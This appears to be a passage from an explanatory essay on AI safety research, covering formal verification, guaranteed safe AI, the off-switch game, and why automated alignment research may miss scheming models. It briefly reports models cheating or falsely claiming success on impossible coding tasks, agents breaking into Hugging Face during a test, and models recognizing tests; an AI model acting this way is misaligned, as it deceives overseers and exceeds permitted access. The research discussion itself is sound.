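Researchers can also prove that a model is right at least a certain share of the time. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) did this for one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the approach as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy.

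Suppose the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 16.8 million possible lists proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. An explanation might be that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A program can then go through the 4,096 pairs of numbers, measure how much more attention the larger one gets, and work out the worst case for a whole list.

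The experiments gave preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network makes proofs shorter. Proof length is also a more demanding test of an explanation than a faithfulness score, because just listing every part of the network doesn't shorten the proof.

The main obstacle was that a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation dismissed as noise. If 100 small errors can each shift the result by 0.1 in either direction, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, but the proof has to allow for 10. It would therefore fail even for a model that always gets the right answer by a margin of 5. The method's first tests used only toy models, and this problem gets worse as errors build up through a network.

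### Verified software around a model

Some useful safety claims don't mention the neural network. A proof that a sandbox has no way out holds for any model inside it. The best-known precedent is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code has a formal proof of correctness. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One of the test systems was a manned helicopter.

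*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests other modest targets, such as DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. It also mentions that attackers have broken into verified systems through the hardware. A proof about a program usually assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores there, which is false if an attacker flips bits in the memory chips.

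### Guaranteed safe AI

The main proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues is far more ambitious. They want advanced AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires a mathematical model of how a system's actions affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof.

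They argue that testing can't provide this confidence. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The examples vary a lot in how close they are to a formal statement. For an AI system that translates code into another language, the specification is that the new program behaves the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. For a medical assistant, the specification is that the system should "precisely diagnose diseases", and the world model is a model of the human body. Programmers can sometimes state the first specification exactly, but nobody knows how to do that for the second.

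The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the main programme built on these ideas. The programme originally planned to train specialized AI systems, show that they could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025 it dropped the plan to train specialized systems because general models were improving faster than expected, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

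Nora Ammann, who has since become director, published a new plan in May 2026 that moves £18 million into open-source tools for formal modelling and proof, starting with cybersecurity. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027 and now aims mainly to make software and infrastructure more resilient.

### Writing "does not deceive" as a formal statement

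Here is an attempt at a definition of honesty in Lean:

```
def Honest (M : Model) : Prop :=
  ∀ (x : Prompt) (s : Claim), Asserts M x s → Believes M x s
```

Suppose we define a model M as honest if it believes every claim s that it asserts in reply to any prompt x. Lean will accept this definition once someone defines `Asserts` and `Believes`, which is the hard part. If "believes s" means "answers yes when asked whether s is true", a consistent liar counts as honest. If we instead define belief by the output of a probe on the model's activations, any theorem is about the probe's output, and researchers have few reliable examples of deception to test a probe on. Under either definition, a model also counts as honest if it never asserts anything or if it misleads people only by leaving things out. Misformalizations like these can make an open mathematical problem look solved, and in alignment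 they could make a deceptive system look safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They say that verifying such a claim needs a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs, and that people disagree about borderline cases of "harm". They also warn that a measurable proxy may stop tracking harm once a system optimizes against it.

One proposal is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone without defining what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly. This works for physical accidents, but it doesn't help with deception, because "does not deceive" is already a claim about the whole system and is still hard to state formally. Another option is a stricter condition that is easier to state, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. But this could also rule out most of what people want an AI to do.

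They also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too. That is true, but people are more likely to rely on a theorem than on a benchmark score, so a mistake in the theorem's statement can do more damage.

### The world model has no proof

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, picks out two critiques as the most substantive. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly which threats they are worried about. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, accurate data about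 the world would be hard to get.

The drone controller from the competition is a small example. The verifier has to prove that the controller keeps the drone stable, but a second neural network that approximates the physics computes the drone's motion. The proof therefore shows that the controller stabilizes this approximation, not necessarily a real drone.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 per cent and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require an ε of about one in 100,000, and evidence that the model's error rate is that low.

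A world model can also allow for a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. This is safer but makes the verifier stricter. If the model assumes a pedestrian could step into the road at any moment, the verifier may approve only a car that drives very slowly.

They also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is the strongest reply, since engineers can at least inspect and dispute a written assumption. Their other argument is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a dangerous AI needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof needs a world model that is right about every plan the AI might choose.

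### Is proof impossible or just expensive?

Another objection, from computability theory, is that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it is safe. Some researchers have concluded that nobody can show a superintelligent AI to be safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), answers that people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can therefore choose to build programs that are easy to reason about.

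The more practical objection is the computation required, since today's verifiers struggle with networks far smaller than a modern language model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing neural networks with ordinary code where possible, perhaps code that an AI writes. They would also accept a proof about an AI's output instead of the AI itself. For example, a verifier could check each proposed schedule for a power grid, however large the network that proposed it. AlphaEvolve's evaluators work the same way. This approach suits tasks that end in a plan or program people can specify, but it is less useful for a chatbot giving personal advice.

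### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026 proofs became much easier to find. AlphaProof Nexus solved open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, and Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a 17-million-line Lean proof in about six weeks. Verified software should benefit most because, as Ammann notes, the effort needed to verify a system has historically grown too fast with its size.

Suppose a team needs three months to specify a piece of software and three years to prove it correct. If an AI finds the proof in a week, the project shrinks from 39 months to just over three, and the specification takes more than 90 per cent of that time. Ammann expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and surrounding assumptions, and one part of the ARIA programme develops ways for people to audit them.

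A stronger prover is also more likely to exploit a loose specification, but it can help people find the flaw first. If asked to prove that a silent model satisfies `Honest`, it would succeed at once, and whoever wrote the definition would see the mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree, though people would still have to decide which one they meant.

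For large neural networks, better search helps only if a proof of manageable length exists. A proof of seventeen million lines turned out to be manageable, but one with a separate argument for each of a quadrillion cases would not be. The results on compact proofs suggest that shorter proofs come from understanding the network, and nobody yet understands a large network well enough to write a proof of manageable length.

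AI can also reduce the work of building verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, using Anthropic's Claude Code for two months. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it. But these results are only evidence from tests. Until such tools produce proofs that a small checker can confirm, users have to trust code that an AI wrote.

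### Theorems about ideal agents

Lean can also check theorems about idealized agents, including some about whether an AI would let people correct it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI and a person share a goal that only the person knows, so the AI has a reason to listen to the person.

The off-switch game is a simple version. Suppose an AI thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Asking first is worth 6 on average if the person allows the action only when it is good. In general, if U is the value of the action, asking is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least 0 and at least the average of U. Lean could check a proof of this in a few lines.

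The theorem assumes that the person always judges correctly. If the person is wrong 45 per cent of the time, asking is worth 1.5, so the AI does better by acting. The more confident the AI is, the more reliable the person must be for asking to be the better choice. If the AI is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9, while asking somebody who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth 8.5.

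The theorem also assumes that the AI chooses whatever has the highest expected value for the person. Training does not guarantee that a language model will do this, and a proof about the game cannot guarantee it either. Researchers would have to support the assumption with experiments on the real model, which face the same difficulties as other measurements of alignment. A theorem that a training procedure eventually produces safe behaviour would also need experimental support, because real training uses limited time and data.

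Impossibility results often carry over more easily from ideal learners to real ones. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data about people's choices don't determine their preferences uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. Someone who always picks tea over coffee might like tea slightly more or far more, and the choices would look the same. If a perfect learner can't tell the difference with endless data of this kind, a real one can't with less.

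## Which judgements in alignment research have no evaluator?

Scores and proofs settle narrow claims, but someone then has to decide what those claims mean for the model a company wants to release. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could fail at this step. They argue that even agents with no hidden agenda, working under careful human reviewers, could build a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe.

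They picture a chain of AI models. Each model helps people study its successor and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the model after it. One mistaken assessment could therefore lead the company to use a scheming model to assess the next one.

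### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues borrow the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success and answers that experts reliably agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Leike's examples in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* include judging which of two replies is less offensive, and whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. For now companies can pay people to make these judgements, but he expects that to stop working eventually.

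Many fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they couldn't write down a rule for it. Tasks are harder to judge when people keep making errors in the same direction. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

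A safety assessment depends on at least two of these difficult fuzzy tasks. Researchers have to decide what they can infer from a proxy about the property they care about, and combine many pieces of evidence into one estimate. Work that looks crisp also involves smaller fuzzy judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting that might provoke them, interpret the transcripts, and decide what to report.

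### From the proxy to the real property

People want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance. Researchers can't test this by giving it the chance, so they use proxies such as honesty tests, probes and models with planted flaws.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much the usual proxies can leave out. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the agents' behaviour. Standard alignment tests did not measure most of what the agents had done, and safety researchers had not singled it out as especially worrying. The team reproduced the behaviour only because it knew what to look for, and even then the work was slow.

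So a model could have passed the standard tests and still behaved this way. Researchers can now write a test for each of these behaviours, and a program may be able to score it, but no program can check whether the list of behaviours is long enough.

### Five tests with one flaw in common

Suppose a company runs five tests on a new model, and each test misses a misaligned model 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all five will miss it 0.1⁵ of the time, or once in 100,000 cases.

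Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from one shared flaw. For example, all five tests might fail on a model that can tell when people are testing it. All five would then miss together about 5 per cent of the time, which is 5,000 times as often as the company would have calculated by assuming that the tests fail independently.

| Share of each test's misses caused by the shared flaw | Chance that all five tests miss |
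|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | About 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

Even a tiny overlap invalidates the calculation. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is right within a factor of two only if the shared flaw causes no more than about one in 10,000 of a test's misses. To observe 10,000 misses by one test, the company would have to run it on 100,000 misaligned models, and the largest recent collection of models with planted flaws has 56.

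The overlap also determines how much reassurance extra tests can give. If the company initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, and the tests never raise a false alarm, passing one test lowers that chance to about 1.1 per cent. Passing all five lowers it to about one in a million if the tests are independent, but only to about 0.55 per cent if half the misses come from the shared flaw.

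Safety engineers dealt with shared failures long before AI. They call the fraction of failures that are shared the beta factor and estimate it with a structured checklist, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together. The paper compares seven alignment techniques with seven ways of failing and tentatively concludes that many of the failures are shared. A mediocre technique with unusual weaknesses can therefore be more useful than a better one that fails in the same situations as the others.

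Comparing tests two at a time won't always reveal that they tend to miss the same models. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of misaligned model. One kind gets past only test A, one only B, one only C, and the last gets past all three. Each test misses half of the models, and any two tests both miss a quarter, as independent tests would. But all three tests also miss a quarter, while three independent tests would all miss only an eighth.

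The overlap can also change from one model to the next. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training, which would invalidate at once every study that had assumed this was impossible. A company could reduce the problem by relying on a few key studies, but then it has to trust whoever chose them, and that may be an AI agent.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

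Human researchers share assumptions and blind spots too, but Bowkis and colleagues think errors in AI-generated research will be harder to find, partly because of the pressure to please reviewers.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might spot that, but models can pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text and why. Some arguments about very capable AI may rely on concepts that people can't follow. There will also be far more research to read, and hurried reviewers miss more. If agents invent the metrics that other agents optimize, a flaw in one metric will affect all the work that uses it.

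Some of these errors are already common. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch errors like these fairly easily, because any apparent success on a task known to be impossible must be false.

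The best-measured difference is how much different models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. If both models had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On one leaderboard, pairs of models agreed about 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and also that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

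This makes asking several models much less useful. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A group of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested a panel of 32 and found only about two independent votes.

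Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. Nobody has made the same measurement on judgements about alignment research. But models' mistakes also overlap in programming, where the right answer is much clearer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes work by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 problems. A majority vote of five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their mistakes had been independent.

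One reply is that people know AI research contains hidden mistakes and will give it less weight. That would reduce overconfidence, but it would also lose much of the benefit of automating the research. To decide how much less weight to give the research, they would also need to know how much the mistakes overlap.

### What mathematicians don't have to worry about

Mathematicians can combine accepted theorems without losing any certainty. If one theorem proves A and another proves that A implies B, then B is true. Lean's kernel checks this step like any other, and a single command lists every axiom behind the result, including any that the theorems share. No comparable check exists for combining ten experimental papers that all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do.

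A wrong result in mathematics also does little damage before someone corrects it. When Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, its developers fixed the bug and nobody was harmed. In other sciences, later experiments also expose mistakes, though more slowly. But people deploy models based on safety assessments, and if an assessment is too optimistic, the first evidence of the mistake could be a catastrophe.

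Charlie Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. He sees a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Releasing a model and watching what it does would be the most direct test. Testing it in a sandbox is safer, but people then have to guess what would happen outside the sandbox. This problem mostly doesn't arise in research that aims only to make models more capable, so that research may be easier to automate.

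### Grounds for optimism

Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says he was worried in early 2025, when models trained heavily by trial and error were lying and cheating on tests. Within six months, Anthropic's automated audits showed large improvements, and simple changes to the training data almost eliminated some harmful behaviour. He calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

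He also thinks people need only build a model they can trust that is as good at alignment research as they are, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He expects alignment researchers to be able to read its work because it is in their own field, and he thinks the model could solve the whole problem if humans eventually could. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

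Automating alignment research depends on people being able to recognize when it is done well. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that people judging a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to do it well, but they may not have that evidence about an AI. He still thinks there is a real chance of success, because much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He worries more about conceptual research, where the only check is often that "humans think about it". He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using huge amounts of it to test ways of supervising the conceptual work.

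Chen and colleagues similarly argue for starting with well-measured failures such as sycophancy and jailbreaks. Public benchmarks for these already exist, and progress is slow mainly because human researchers have little time. The best methods their agents found also worked on hidden benchmarks and larger models, which is good but limited evidence for this approach. People chose the benchmarks, and the Hugging Face incident involved behaviours that few people would have thought to include.

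Leike accepts that some research judgements may resist measurement. Researchers could write a scoring guide and revise it until it became hard to exploit, or have models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication protects well against luck but much less against flaws that every replication shares, and there may be many of those if the same model does all the replicating. Leike also says that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from careful reasoning, so they are poor tests of methods that encourage it.

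### Training on tasks that people can check

A model might learn judgement from tasks that are easier to score. Suppose people want an AI to design an experiment that tests whether another model is honest. They can't reliably score such designs, but they can train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests. It may have to learn a lot about what drives models' behaviour to predict these results well, and that knowledge might help it design the experiment.

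But the AI learns only what happens in those tests. If they measure honesty poorly, it will become good at predicting poor measures. To find out whether its skill carries over, people would have to judge its experimental designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

Models have improved at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues don't find this reassuring because people can judge writing fairly well and train models on those judgements. Anthropic's April experiment is more relevant. Its best method transferred unevenly to new tasks, but all its tasks had answer keys, so the experiment can't show how far skill transfers to a task without one.

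Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict the transfer or get better at judging the difficult task itself.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

Methods for the second approach usually divide a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person. Each debater has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so ideally the judge has to settle only that step.

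The newest evidence from human judges is mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments in which 507 participants chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. After participants read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy was highest when groups decided by weighted vote, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

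People who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0. When several copies of the same AI judge deliberated, the only copy to start with the right answer gave it up more often than the only copy to start with the wrong answer corrected it.

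In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Further rounds of argument gave no additional improvement.

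In these tasks a critic can offer a certificate, an input on which the code fails, and the judge can confirm the failure. In a dispute about whether an honesty test predicts a model's behaviour after release, the critic may have no certificate to offer. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to fuzzier tasks. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This still requires such points to exist.

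Bowkis and colleagues worry that, with all these methods, some of the smaller questions will be fuzzy too, such as how far the results of an experiment on a model with a planted flaw apply to a model without one. Dividing the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. They also worry about how to combine the answers. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so the judge can reject it by finding one bad link. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to do that.

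Training debaters adds a risk, because they learn whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They cite another in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method.

To make progress, researchers need fuzzy tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for experts but hard for other people, or research projects finished after a model's training cutoff. They also propose condensing a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring the result by whether another AI agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. In another exercise, one team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help. This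 would show which planted errors reviewers miss, though agents may make different kinds of errors unprompted.
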